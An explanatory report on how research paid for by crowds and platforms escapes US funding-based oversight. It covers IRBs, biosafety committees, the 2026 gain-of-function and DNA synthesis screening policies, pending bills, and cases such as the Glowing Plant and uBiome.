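# Oversight of capability research funded by crowds and platforms

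## What is crowd-funded and platform-funded capability research?

Capability research is work meant to let a technology do something new, or do an old thing better or more cheaply. It doesn't include work such as a study of how climate change affects oak trees. One example is a crowdfunded project that aimed to engineer the gut bacterium E. coli to turn waste Styrofoam into biodegradable plastic. *Funding the future?* (Katz, 2020), a thesis on the ethics of crowdfunded research, lists it among the campaigns that beat their targets on Experiment.com, a website where researchers ask the public for money. A comparable project in AI might be one person fine-tuning an open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) to write better computer code. Fine-tuning means training the model further. It costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, so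 a single hobbyist can often afford it.

Companies, universities and governments pay for most capability research. The public supports a smaller amount with money or computing power. Crowdfunding means raising money for a project from many people in small sums, usually through a website. A platform is any service that independent projects use to raise money, rent or pool computing power, or publish results, and some platforms also give grants. Neither the plastic project nor the coding model is alarming, but the same channels could support a dangerous project. Research councils, the public bodies that fund science, have traditionally hindered unethical or dangerous work, as The Biologist's *Focus on...Crowdfunding science* points out, but a crowd has no equivalent body.

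### How the money arrives, and what the funder sees

In reward crowdfunding, used by Kickstarter and similar general sites, backers pledge money and get something in return, often the product itself. Most sites use an all-or-nothing rule, so nobody pays unless pledges reach the target by a deadline. Before pledging, a backer sees a pitch, typically a short video, a description and a list of rewards. The sites also review the pitch, mainly to protect buyers or enforce their own content rules. Kickstarter tells users that a project only has to follow the rules, whether or not its staff expect it to succeed. BackerKit, a rival, asks for evidence that creators have delivered, or nearly delivered, the rewards they promised in earlier campaigns.

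Donors get no product in return. *Anatomy of the Crowd4Discovery crowdfunding campaign* (Perlstein, 2013) describes how a team raised $25,460 from "micropatrons" in several countries to find out where amphetamines end up inside mouse brain cells. A donor to a campaign like this reads a research question, a budget and a few biographies, and often knows the researcher. *Crowdfunding scientific research* (Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi, 2019), a study of campaigns on Experiment, cites the site's managers and users as saying that friends and family make up more than half of backers on average. Patronage in the stricter sense, where supporters make regular payments to a person, gives the funder less information, since there may be no proposal at all and the patron relies on the person's past work.

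A token sale raises money by selling digital tokens, which are entries on a blockchain that buyers can hold or trade. Some tokens let their holders vote on how to spend the proceeds, including those of VitaDAO, a collective that funds research on ageing. Buyers usually see a "white paper" that sets out the plan, sometimes before anyone has chosen the experiments. Some buyers probably care more about the resale price than the science.

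Other projects ask for computing power instead of money. Volunteers for Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, install a program that downloads small pieces of a calculation, runs them and sends back the results. Volunteers can read about the project's aims, but they would learn almost nothing by inspecting the pieces. AI collectives have trained models on pooled machines in a similar way.

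With small platform grants, one informed person chooses projects in place of the crowd. Lang's *Science Angels* describes a scheme in which foundations and companies provide the money, and selected scientists each get $50,000 to $100,000 to give to projects on Experiment as they see fit. Each "angel" decides how to recruit and choose projects, so how much the funder knows depends on what the angel asks. Lang's later essay, *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, counts some 250 grants in three years, mostly under $10,000, from a foundation with one half-time employee and a few dozen angels. This is an inexpensive way to get early ideas started, but it leaves very few people to check them.

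### What the review bodies are for

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The board decides whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the importance of the knowledge, according to Campbell University's *Investigator Research Protocol* (2018). Northeastern University's *Designing human subject research* (2023) summarises the three principles behind that judgement, which come from the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics: people choose whether to take part once they know what is involved, the benefits outweigh the risks, and the selection of participants is fair. A project may be exempt, get an expedited review or go to the full board, according to Elon University's *What is the Institutional Review Board (IRB), and what is its purpose?*. Lindenwood University warns its staff that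 a board can't approve research after the fact. Under US rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, so a study could treat its volunteers well, pass review and still produce something dangerous.

An institutional biosafety committee, or IBC, reviews an institution's work with genetically modified organisms and similar hazards to protect laboratory workers, neighbours and the environment. It considers what the organism is, what the added genes do, how much containment the work needs (from an ordinary bench to a sealed room with filtered air) and whether the staff are trained for it. A university researcher planning to engineer E. coli would normally tell the IBC, even if the only thing to confirm was that the strain was harmless.

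A publication norm is a shared expectation about what to release, when, and after what review. It takes effect once the research is done. Journals enforce one well-known norm. EGAP, a political science research network, warns that academic journals won't publish human-subjects data that researchers gathered without ethics approval or an exemption. Other norms cover dangerous details, such as whether a biologist should leave a step out of a paper, or whether an AI developer should describe a model's performance without releasing the model. Norms like these most strongly influence people who want what a journal or an employer can offer.

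### Who pays and who employs

A project's funding source can vary independently of whether its researcher belongs to an institution, though the two are easily confused. This gives four combinations.

In the familiar arrangement, an institution funds a researcher who works at one. Cindy Wu, later a co-founder of Experiment, was a research assistant at the University of Washington when she wanted to try repurposing an anthrax treatment for staph infections. Her adviser told her that she needed too little money and had too little preliminary data for the usual funders, and eventually paid for the work from another grant, as Yan recounts in *Research Funding*. A crowd can also pay a researcher who has an institution. David Nutt and Robin Carhart-Harris, both then at Imperial College London, turned to crowdfunding for the project that produced their images of the brain under LSD, according to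 The Biologist.

The two remaining combinations are institutional funding and crowd funding for independent researchers, and the inventors of OpenROV, a cheap open-source underwater robot, received both. Lang and a partner were working on it as private individuals in 2012 when a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave them just over $7,000 for parts. They then raised another $111,000 on Kickstarter.

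An employer can review a researcher's crowdfunded project only if it requires the researcher to submit it, so belonging to an institution doesn't guarantee review. The University of Waterloo's notice *Experiment.com crowdfunding opportunity* requires the research office to vet each project before Experiment posts it. The University of Illinois tells researchers that money they crowdfund would probably count as their own income, which suggests that some of it never passes through the university's accounts.

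### How much crowdfunded science is independent?

The best evidence comes from Sauermann and colleagues, who gathered the campaigns launched on Experiment from its start in May 2012 whose outcomes were known by August 2015. After dropping 16 with incomplete pages, they had 725 campaigns with 1,148 creators, whose affiliations they coded by hand. Forty-eight per cent of the campaigns reached their target, compared with 36% on Kickstarter. The US National Institutes of Health funded 16% of new research applications in 2015.

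Successful campaigns raised small sums, with a median of $3,105. The mean, $12,652, is a poorer guide because a single campaign, for the rare illness Batten disease, raised more than $2.6 million of the $4.37 million total. On average, creators budgeted 60% of the money for materials, equipment and services, and only 3% for their own pay. The money pays for a pilot study or a piece of equipment, while somebody else provides the researcher's salary or student stipend.

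Among creators, 81% belonged to educational institutions, 5% to firms and 8% to other organisations such as museums and non-profits, while about 5% were independent. Most crowdfunded science in the sample therefore had an institution behind it, and the gap in oversight concerns a minority of campaigns. That minority is smaller still for capability research. The study's nearest category, the development of devices, tools, software or methods, covers 12% of campaigns. If independent researchers ran development projects at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for about five such campaigns out of 725. The true number could be several times higher but would still be small. Independent researchers may well prefer building things, and some projects in the "research" category, such as testing a drug, also extend capabilities.

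The 5% figure may be too low for crowd-funded work in general. VCPost's *San Francisco's uses crowdfunding to to push scientific research* (2014) reported that Experiment opened to a wider range of groups only in February 2014, so part of the sample dates from a more restricted period. The sample also excludes Kickstarter campaigns, token sales, donated computing power and everything after 2015. The 81% figure needs care too, because "educational institution" includes high schools, and the coding shows where a person worked or studied, not whether anyone there had looked at the project.

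Sauermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in fundraising success between creators at educational institutions and everyone else. Success also didn't depend on how much a project's description emphasized risk and uncertainty. However, they measured this by counting words like "might" and "failure", which have more to do with the chance that an experiment won't work than with the chance that it hurts someone. The result therefore can't settle whether crowds would avoid a hazardous project, and it gives no reason to rely on them to do so.

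### What the science sites check

Experiment chose nine of 100 applicants for its first projects in April 2012, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). By 2020, Katz found, its staff were interviewing researchers and checking that each proposal had a clear question, accurate science and a feasible plan. The company did not publish how many proposals it rejected. Katz sees a conflict of interest in its 8% fee, because Experiment earns money only from projects it approves. The company says profitability plays no part in the review.

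Other sites used different criteria to select projects. Muenz, in *A Look at Science-Specific Crowdfunding Sites*, reports that Crowd.Science took only high-quality projects from "reputable institutions or people", while FutSci ran a background check to verify identity and had a scientific advisory committee assess each project's feasibility, plausibility and budget. These checks assess whether donors' money will be well spent, and none of the criteria concerns harm that the results could do to people outside the project, though a committee like FutSci's might well notice an obviously dangerous proposal.

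Experiment's one requirement beyond value for money is that projects with human or animal subjects show approval from an institutional review committee. The rule suits academics, but how it applies to anyone else is less clear. Sauermann and colleagues describe it as a requirement on academic researchers, and doubt that all creators outside academia understand and follow ethical guidelines. Katz describes it as covering every such project, in which case an independent researcher would have to find a board willing to review the work. uBiome, a start-up that raised over $350,000 from a crowd to sequence people's microbes, had to work out whether and how to seek institutional review board (IRB) approval, according to its contribution to Scientific American's *Crowdfunding and IRBs*. On either reading, the rule leaves out a good deal of capability research, such as the Styrofoam project or fine-tuning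 a model to write code, because that work needs no human or animal subjects.

Experiment has little involvement in a project after its campaign closes. Under its *Terms of Use*, the company does not oversee how projects perform and cannot guarantee that users are who they say they are. It may cancel a listing, or seek a refund if a researcher misuses the money, but has no obligation to do either. Baylor College of Medicine's *Crowdfunding science* notes that crowdfunded projects also lack the reporting requirements of a federal grant. Donors may therefore have only the researcher's own updates to rely on.

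## Why does research oversight depend on who pays?

Most research oversight in the United States works through the federal government's very large research budget, and researchers don't need a general licence. A federal agency sets terms for a grant, a university accepts them, and a university committee checks that researchers comply. If they don't, the university can lose its funds. A rule of this kind, called a funding condition, binds researchers only because they or their institution accept a funder's money.

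The arrangement has practical advantages. An agency can often add a condition to its grants without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A university with hundreds of grants will usually take the condition seriously, since one careless laboratory could cost the others their money. The committees are also close to the work and understand it. But people who neither take grants nor work for anyone who does never agree to these conditions.

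### Human subjects and engineered organisms

The Common Rule, the main U.S. federal regulation on research with human subjects, applies to studies that participating federal agencies conduct or support. A university that wants their money must sign a written assurance that it will comply, and its institutional review board must approve each non-exempt study they support. If the university breaks the terms, an agency can suspend or end its support. Many universities send privately funded studies to the same board, but largely because their own policies require it.

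Even without federal money, the law requires a board for research on medical products that need government approval before sale, as Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023) point out in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, a review of the US law on genetic research outside universities and companies. A start-up testing a new drug on volunteers therefore needs a board, however it is funded. A hobbyist who asks volunteers about their sleep probably doesn't. uBiome was uncertain about its own study, which fell between these two cases.

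For engineered organisms, the equivalent rules are the NIH Guidelines, introduced nearly 50 years ago by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. They cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or built. An institution with NIH support for such work must register its institutional biosafety committee with the agency, update the committee's membership list every year, and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days. Once a university is subject to the Guidelines, they apply to all its work of this type, including projects that a company or a crowd pays for.

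NIH proposed a replacement for the Guidelines in August 2026. The draft, set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend oversight to biomedical laboratory research with disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease), engineered or not. A researcher growing an unmodified but dangerous bacterium would have to follow the biosafety policy for the first time. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). Individual committee members could approve some lower-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee, which the Guidelines don't allow, and institutions would have to post their incident reports on a public website.

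The draft policy would still apply as a term of award. It would cover all relevant projects at institutions that receive any NIH funding, regardless of who pays for each project, but none at other institutions. NIH asked the public how it might encourage those other institutions to comply voluntarily, since a funder can do little more than encourage people it doesn't fund. NIH stopped taking comments on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version is published.

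### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The same limit appears in a much stricter set of rules. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen or toxin in ways that make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts, often to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the "dangerous" kind. Work counts as dangerous if it could have significant negative consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

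- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that could lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money after outside review. The researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution first analyse the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A government-wide review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects don't fall into either category. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop and notify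 the agency within 24 hours.

Violators can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the institution. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. A university that falsely certified its compliance could therefore face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

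The policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal life sciences funds, institutions that receive them, and the agencies that provide them. An institution that receives these funds must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work that others pay for. Each year it must tell its main federal life sciences funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research with non-federal support. However, the ban and the outside review apply only to federal funding. As the policy is worded, a university could use a donor's money for an experiment that no agency was allowed to fund, as long as it reported the work and broke no other law. The government strongly encourages universities to stop such research but doesn't order them to.

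Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, but not doing so may count against them when they later seek federal grants or contracts. That gives a real incentive to a start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the army, but hardly any to a hobbyist. The definition of a research institution includes sole proprietorships, so the encouragement covers one-person businesses. It's less clear that it covers someone with a laboratory at home.

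The U.S. Government acknowledges this gap in the policy's first footnote, saying it would need further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities. A working group of federal agencies will consider laws or regulations for privately funded work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covers an objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which considers the prohibited categories so broad that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would prefer to invest in safer facilities and better training. If the society is right, a law that copied the policy's definition would cause the same problem in private laboratories.

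The policy mostly exempts computational research. Scientists may build software or models and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a designed organism that would meet the policy's definitions. The policy would therefore usually not affect someone who trains a biological AI model on a rented computer, even if a federal grant paid for the computer. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

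### Buying synthetic DNA

Researchers can order a gene from a company or make it on a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that assembles DNA in the laboratory. Screening means checking the requested sequence against known hazards and verifying who the customer is. Concern about the technology grew after researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and companies began screening voluntarily later that decade, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, then turned to funding conditions. In April 2024 the White House science office released a framework requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR,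 the federal health preparedness agency. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. It will require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal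 authorities such as the FBI. The penalties resemble those in the July policy: loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability under the False Claims Act. The government is phasing in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

This is a clear improvement on trusting suppliers to describe their own screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Science*, reports the views of three US researchers who broadly welcome the policy but see ways around it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could order short pieces from several suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules cover new benchtop machines while many older ones remain in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so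 quickly.

Besides these weaknesses, the policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals without federal funding. It states a hope that all orders will be screened but has no means of enforcing this. A supplier that has customers with and without federal funding may find it simpler to screen everyone, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that nothing compels it to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Screening therefore depends on who pays, though in a slightly different way from committee review. The supplier does the screening, and independent researchers have to use suppliers too, but only buyers with federal money have a duty to choose a careful one.

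### The bills that would cover every supplier

Two bills in Congress would place the duty on suppliers instead. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, or sells them the equipment to make it. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write the regulations. Suppliers would have to screen for sequences on an official list and verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose. They would also share information that could expose a dangerous order split among several companies, which addresses Esvelt's worry. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual who broke the rules, or $750,000 against a company.

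Under the bill, suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimacy, and could skip customer checks for clearly harmless sequences. An independent researcher might notice no difference when ordering an ordinary gene, but would probably wait longer than a professor for part of a pathogen. The extra wait seems reasonable, provided that suppliers don't turn away unaffiliated customers to avoid the work of checking them.

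Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House bill dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup's page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had passed by 12 November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

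Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis has been delayed despite support from industry. Leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed a June 2026 open letter calling for it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen would benefit from a law that made their cheaper competitors do the same. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Hopkins also suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers.

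The House has passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill supports voluntary standards, and the committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help suppliers that want to screen, but wouldn't get unwilling suppliers to do so.

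### Laws that apply whoever pays

Some US laws already apply to people who have no funder or employer. These laws mostly regulate products, listed pathogens or releases into the environment, and they don't cover research as such.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats gene therapies as biological drugs, including those that people make at home. In 2017 it declared that it is illegal to sell do-it-yourself gene therapy kits for self-administration without its authorisation. In a 2023 review, Mehlman and colleagues describe several limits on this power. The FDA has no authority over a treatment made without any product or component from interstate commerce, or over instructions that aren't tied to a product. It might need a warrant to inspect a home. It also couldn't afford to police thousands of tiny laboratories, and by the time of the review it had taken no enforcement action against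 any particular nonconventional experimenter.

Environmental law has similar gaps. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates microbial pesticides and some other engineered microbes, but its authority over those other microbes concerns commercial activity, and it's unclear whether it extends to a hobbyist who sells nothing. The Department of Agriculture regulates field trials and sales of engineered plants if their makers used a known plant pest, such as a bacterium that infects crops. That rule did not cover the crowdfunded Glowing Plant. The department has acknowledged that it lacks authority over crops altered with the latest gene-editing methods, according to the review.

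The select-agent rules are much tighter. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and people with access to them must pass a security check. A private company or a hobbyist needs the same permission as a university, and the July 2026 policy leaves these rules in force. However, the rules work from a list, so a person who made an unlisted microbe more dangerous could fall outside them. The July policy's definition is broader and would cover that experiment, but only if federal money paid for it.

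Criminal law prohibits the deliberate or reckless release of an engineered bioweapon, and people harmed by an experiment can sue. Both remedies come after the fact, and Mehlman and colleagues note that the culprit might be unknown, abroad or unable to pay. They found only one state law aimed at this kind of experimentation, a 2019 California law requiring gene therapy kits to carry a warning that they are not for self-administration. No product on sale at the time seems to have met the law's definition of a kit.

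The European Union regulates the activity itself. Directive 2009/41/EC, on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, requires users to assess the risks, place the work in one of four classes and notify a national authority before first using the premises. Work in the two most dangerous classes can't begin without the authority's consent. German law prohibits gene editing outside licensed laboratories. A biologist in Berlin can't avoid these duties by refusing public money, though the authorities can't enforce them in a secret laboratory until they find it.

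### One experiment in four places

A writer for the *New Yorker* with almost no experience of genetics bought a $209 kit and spent a weekend making E. coli resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin by changing a single letter in its genome. The result wasn't alarming, since E. coli with this resistance is already common in American meat. Suppose someone instead used a similar edit to make a disease-causing strain resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it. The strain isn't a select agent, nobody plans to sell it or give it to a person, and experts think the work could meet the July policy's definition of dangerous research. The table shows which US funding conditions would apply once the 2026 policies on high-risk research and DNA screening are fully in force.

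| Setting | Biosafety committee | High-risk research policy | DNA screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, with an NIH grant | Must approve the work | Outside review before funding, and no federal money if the work is dangerous | Must use certified suppliers |
| Same university, with crowd money | Must approve the work | University assesses the work and reports it annually, with no outside review | Probably must use certified suppliers |
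| Company with no federal money | No federal requirement | Encouragement to set up equivalent oversight | No restriction on the buyer |
| Garage | No federal requirement | No duty | No restriction on the buyer |

Replacing the grant with crowd money removes the outside review, which is a serious loss for an experiment like this one. The university's biosafety committee still sees the plan, and a federal agency eventually learns of it. The "probably" in the last column is there because the screening policy applies to recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the university remains a recipient even when a crowd pays for an order.

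Moving the work out of a university changes its oversight more than changing the source of money does. Workplace safety law applies to the company because its employees could become infected, and many companies choose to have biosafety committees. Environmental rules would apply only if the microbe counted as a new commercial organism, and a one-letter edit probably wouldn't make it one. The person in the garage has no employees or biosafety committee. A supplier might refuse to ship to a home address, since some companies have voluntarily agreed to deliver only to businesses, but experimenters told Mehlman and colleagues that suppliers don't check whether the business is real.

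Most of these differences would disappear with a different choice of experiment. If the experiment used a select agent, all four experimenters would have to register before handling it. If they intended to sell the edited organism as a treatment, all four would need the FDA's permission to test it on patients. In Germany, the garage experiment would be illegal.

### Was the existing framework adequate?

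Mehlman and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the US framework, which relies heavily on self-regulation, appeared adequate "at this time". They gave several reasons. Agencies seemed to regulate marketed products effectively, and the FBI was monitoring the community for bioterrorism. Community laboratories supervised their members, with no reports of dangerous lapses. People who experimented on themselves didn't appear to have caused serious harm, and most home laboratories weren't sophisticated enough for work with dangerous pathogens. Mehlman and colleagues also feared that strict regulation would slow useful research and drive experimenters underground, where nobody could advise them. They preferred stronger self-governance, including a voluntary review board.

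Other scholars the review cites wanted more oversight. Landrain and colleagues argued that DIY biology needed a binding way to handle safety. Arthur Caplan and colleagues proposed an international register of DNA sellers, who would have to check that buyers of hazardous material had suitable credentials, facilities and training. In 2010, a US presidential commission on bioethics was already concerned that private researchers had the freedom of science without the institutional norms that make people responsible for using it well.

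The favourable safety record is better evidence about community laboratories than about people working alone, because other members of a laboratory would probably notice a serious accident. The review describes some lone experimenters as highly secretive, so a lack of reports about them is much less reassuring. The reviewers also accept that the point about sophistication could stop being true as equipment and methods improve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that US biosecurity tools haven't kept pace with technology and that the system is structurally unable to detect some classes of threat.

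These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different experiments. The 2023 verdict is sensible for work like making yeast glow, which poses little danger to others and for which a federal review would mostly waste time. It is much less convincing for the narrow group of experiments that the government now refuses to fund, because one success could be disastrous and the absence of past accidents is weak evidence about future ones.

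The United States regulates other hobbies regardless of who pays for them. Mehlman and colleagues cite limits on how high amateur rockets may fly, registration for recreational drones above 0.55 pounds, and a home-brewing allowance of 100 gallons a year per adult. Similar limits are harder to set for biology because a harmless culture and a dangerous one can weigh the same and sit in identical dishes. A rule based on the organism or the DNA sequence would separate them better, which is partly why so many proposals focus on suppliers.

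The fear of driving people underground is also hard to assess. It's plausible, but the reviewers support it with reasoning about incentives, not data. An obvious test would be to find out whether hobbyists in Germany responded to its licensing rule by joining licensed laboratories, giving up gene editing or carrying on in secret.

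## What happened when biology projects were run outside institutions?

Most home biology leaves no public record, but four American projects attracted enough attention to leave a detailed one. Crowds paid for three of them. In the fourth, a group of scientists made a COVID-19 vaccine and tried it on themselves.

### The Glowing Plant

In April 2013 three people from BioCurious, a community laboratory in California, asked Kickstarter's users for $65,000 to engineer a plant that would glow in the dark. They had raised $484,013 when the campaign closed on 6 June, according to Scientific American's *Glowing Plants*. Backers who pledged $40 expected a plant within 12 months, and those who pledged $150 a glowing rose, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Kickstarter’s Glowing Plant Left Backers in the Dark* (2016). The founders also promised seeds to more than 6,000 people, who could have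 planted them wherever they liked.

No biosafety committee or regulator had assessed the seeds. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, and Friends of the Earth petitioned the Department of Agriculture, Kickstarter and the founders to stop the project. According to a teaching case by Racine (2016), *DIY Biology and the Case of the Glowing Plants*, some scientists thought a decorative plant too frivolous to justify any risk to the wild, while others doubted that such a small plant could produce enough energy to glow for long.

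Antony Evans, who led the project, replied that the glow would be no stronger than glow-in-the-dark paint. He admitted to Scientific American that he didn't know how much testing would be appropriate. The team could have used a strain that dies unless its owner waters it with a particular chemical, which would have largely addressed the worry about spread. But Evans said that backers objected strongly when the team raised the idea. This is only one founder's account, but it's more direct evidence of how a crowd treats a safety measure than Experiment's fundraising statistics.

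Evans also said that giving away the seeds was legal, and under the plant-pest rules he was right. Those rules generally applied if a plant pest received the new DNA, supplied any of it or carried it into the cells. Genetic engineers often use Agrobacterium as the carrier because it naturally inserts DNA into plants, but this bacterium also causes plant disease and so counts as a pest. The Glowing Plant team instead used a gene gun, which fires DNA into the cells. The rules could therefore cover one plant and not another with identical new genes, depending on how their makers had inserted the genes.

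The team's company, Glowing Plant, made this argument to the department in October 2014, in *Confirmation of regulatory status of transgenic bioluminescent Arabidopsis thaliana* (2014). The added DNA came from a firefly, a jellyfish and thale cress, the small weed the team was engineering. APHIS, the department's plant health agency, agreed in December, in *Request for confirmation of the regulatory status of transgenic bioluminescent Arabidopsis thaliana* (2014). It relied on the company's description, and warned that its answer covered only this plant and that other regulators might have their own rules.

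The plant in the letter glowed only when someone added a chemical, which the company called "glowing plant fuel". To make a plant that glowed unaided, the team was trying to add six genes to tobacco, and APHIS's answer didn't cover that plant. The six genes never worked together. Plants tend to silence foreign genes that waste their energy, according to Alexander Krichevsky, who had needed three years in a well-equipped university laboratory to make a dimly glowing tobacco plant. In February 2016 Evans's team tested plants they were sure would glow and saw no light. One gene had apparently broken when the team fired it into the plant, so the method that kept the project outside the plant-pest rules may also have contributed to its failure.

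Investors put in more money even as the seeds became two years overdue. Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, accepted the company in 2014, and Evans raised another $250,000 in 2016 on Wefunder, where the public can buy shares in risky private companies. He hoped to subsidise the glowing plant by selling patchouli-scented moss, but contamination ruined the last batch. *Whatever Happened to the Glowing Plant Kickstarter?* reports that the company ran out of money in 2017. A few angry backers asked for refunds, though most comments on Evans's final update were supportive. By then Kickstarter had banned genetically modified organisms as rewards.

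Another company, Light Bio, later made a glowing petunia. APHIS (2023) reviewed the risk from the plant itself and found it unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than other petunias. By February 2025, according to AgbioInvestor's *USDA APHIS to Accept Petitions for Non-Regulated Status* (2025), USDA was again asking whether a plant had components from a pest, so it again matters whether developers insert genes with a gene gun or with Agrobacterium, which is a plant pest.

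### uBiome

uBiome, the microbe-sequencing start-up, raised its money on Indiegogo, another general crowdfunding site. Its customers were also its research subjects. Before the campaign, the founders asked advisers and lawyers at their start-up incubator, part of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whether they needed an IRB. The answer was that they would need one only for federally funded work, clinical trials or publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

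The founders couldn't use UCSF's own institutional review board (IRB), and an outside one would have cost thousands of dollars. They explained in Scientific American that they didn't want to spend that on a campaign that might raise $5. They had a precedent in 23andMe, a consumer genetics company that started in 2006 and got IRB approval in 2010, and one of its co-founders was advising them. So they decided to raise the money first and go to a board afterwards, partly in case they wanted to publish. Journals' expectation of IRB approval therefore had some influence on the project, even though the founders believed no law required them to submit it.

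Several science bloggers, including Janet Stemwedel and Peter Lipson, criticised the decision to wait. The founders said they appreciated the criticism but found some of it personal. They particularly resented comparisons with the Nazis and with the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. They replied that they hadn't yet collected any samples or even manufactured the product.

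This is a good answer to the charge of experimenting on people without approval, but it doesn't fully address the problem of raising money before getting that approval. A company that already has its participants' money has a strong reason to want the board to approve the study, because otherwise it can't run the study and will disappoint its backers. But if approval were required before fundraising, people would have to pay for the review of many projects that never happen.

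The founders' account mentions no action by any authority. A private firm's review board approved the protocol after months of negotiation that took hundreds of hours and hundreds of pages. The founders then proposed a "mini-IRB" for citizen scientists, with a low fixed price and a time limit. It would check that organisers had some ethics training, had thought about the effects on participants and had explained the risks. Public funders or science crowdfunding sites could pay for it. The founders also wanted boards to publish the protocols they approve, because they had been unable to see those of similar projects.

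### Gene-editing kits and public injections

In autumn 2015 Josie Zayner, a biophysicist then known as Josiah, raised over $70,000 on Indiegogo for a $150 kit to edit bacteria at home, as Chardronnet recounts in *Germany launches a legal battle against the DIYbio CRISPR-Cas9 kit* (2017). The kit used CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place. By the summer of 2016 Zayner's company, The ODIN, was selling it worldwide, and customers in the United States didn't need anyone's approval to use it.

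Germany's licensing rule put customers who bought genetic engineering kits at legal risk. Anyone who uses such a kit outside a registered laboratory risks a fine of up to €50,000, and up to three years in prison if engineered organisms escape, according to Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen, the trade inspectorate of Lower Saxony.

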